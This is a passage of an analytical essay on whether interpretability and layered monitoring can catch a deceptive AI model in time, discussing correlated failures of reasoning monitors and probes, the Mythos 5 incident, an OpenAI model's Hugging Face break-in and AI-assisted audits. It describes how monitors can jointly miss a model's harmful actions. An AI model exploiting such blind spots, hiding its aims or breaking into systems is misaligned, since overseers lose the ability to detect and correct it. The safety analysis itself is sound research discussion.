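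The weakest premise here is that methods which do well on measurable problems now will also work on future systems. Researchers can measure a method only on cases where they know the answer, and they won't know it in the case that worries them most, a capable model that hides its aims. The team would presumably reply that full understanding wasn't arriving either, and the record of sparse autoencoders supports them. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes the whole field as having given up hope of a single technique that would make networks understandable.

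In "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI" (2025), Nanda disputes that reading a model's internals could ever certify it as honest. Certification would require a method that misses almost nothing, and he doubts that any current approach can meet that standard, whether it examines a model's internals or its behaviour. He still wants interpretability as one of several layers of defence. In the passage that Henry quotes, he argues that a layer adds value "so long as it has some signal and is de-correlated", even if it misses many things.

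It is doubtful that the layers' mistakes are uncorrelated. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning and a probe each miss 20% of dangerous runs. If their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If they fail on the same runs, together they still miss 20%, and the second layer adds nothing. The Mythos 5 case suggests how they could fail together. If the model's reasoning had led it to treat the internet as a simulation, its activations would probably represent a simulation too, and a probe for "real harm" would give a low score for the same reason the text monitor did.

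Anthropic found weak evidence of a mismatch between the model's statements and its internal state, which suggests that the overlap is incomplete. A developer could measure the overlap by running both monitors on the same known incidents and counting those that both miss.

Optimists expect AI to speed up the research. If agents can do the work, they argue, every doubling in capability also speeds up progress in understanding models. Hyperdimensional imagines a near-perfect "brain scan" supervising models in real time, though it considers the field still far from that. The reactions that thezvi collected to Cammarata's essay, whose audit relied on AI tools, include the hope that work on AI safety can now become a normal science. One observer noted that the most excited replies came from people at OpenAI who don't work on interpretability, while interpretability researchers were calmer.

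Whether the translation can arrive in time depends on checking, which agents haven't sped up nearly as much as the rest of the work. Suppose agents do 80% of the work on an explanation instantly, while people spend as long as before on the remaining 20%. The work then goes five times faster. But task length, which doubles every four months, also grows fivefold in a little over nine months. To keep up, people would have to hand over more and more of the checking too.

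METR's investigation is a realistic trial of this arrangement. It would have been impossible in six days without AI agents, but the researchers believe that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors. They also noticed that the agents often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which is a serious fault in an investigator. Better models may make fewer such errors, but people would need a way to check this without relying on the models themselves.

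The remaining proposal is to slow the development of more capable models. Anthropic supports a coordinated and verifiable slowdown, partly because nobody yet knows how to build tests that give a representative picture of how a model behaves in use. If task length doubled every eight months instead of every four, a year's delay would mean tasks 2.8 times as long instead of eight times.

Slowing AI development helps only if interpretability research doesn't slow down as well. The hours needed to check explanations suggest that this research is currently limited more by people's time than by the strength of the models, so a slowdown could help a lot. It would help little if the optimists are right that interpretability advances mainly because stronger models do the work.

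Developers would also have to slow down together, since one company stopping alone would not make the others' models any easier to understand. A slowdown meant to give researchers time would have to halt the training of stronger models but keep existing ones running for them to study. When OpenAI shut down the model behind the Hugging Face break-in, its own researchers could no longer study it.
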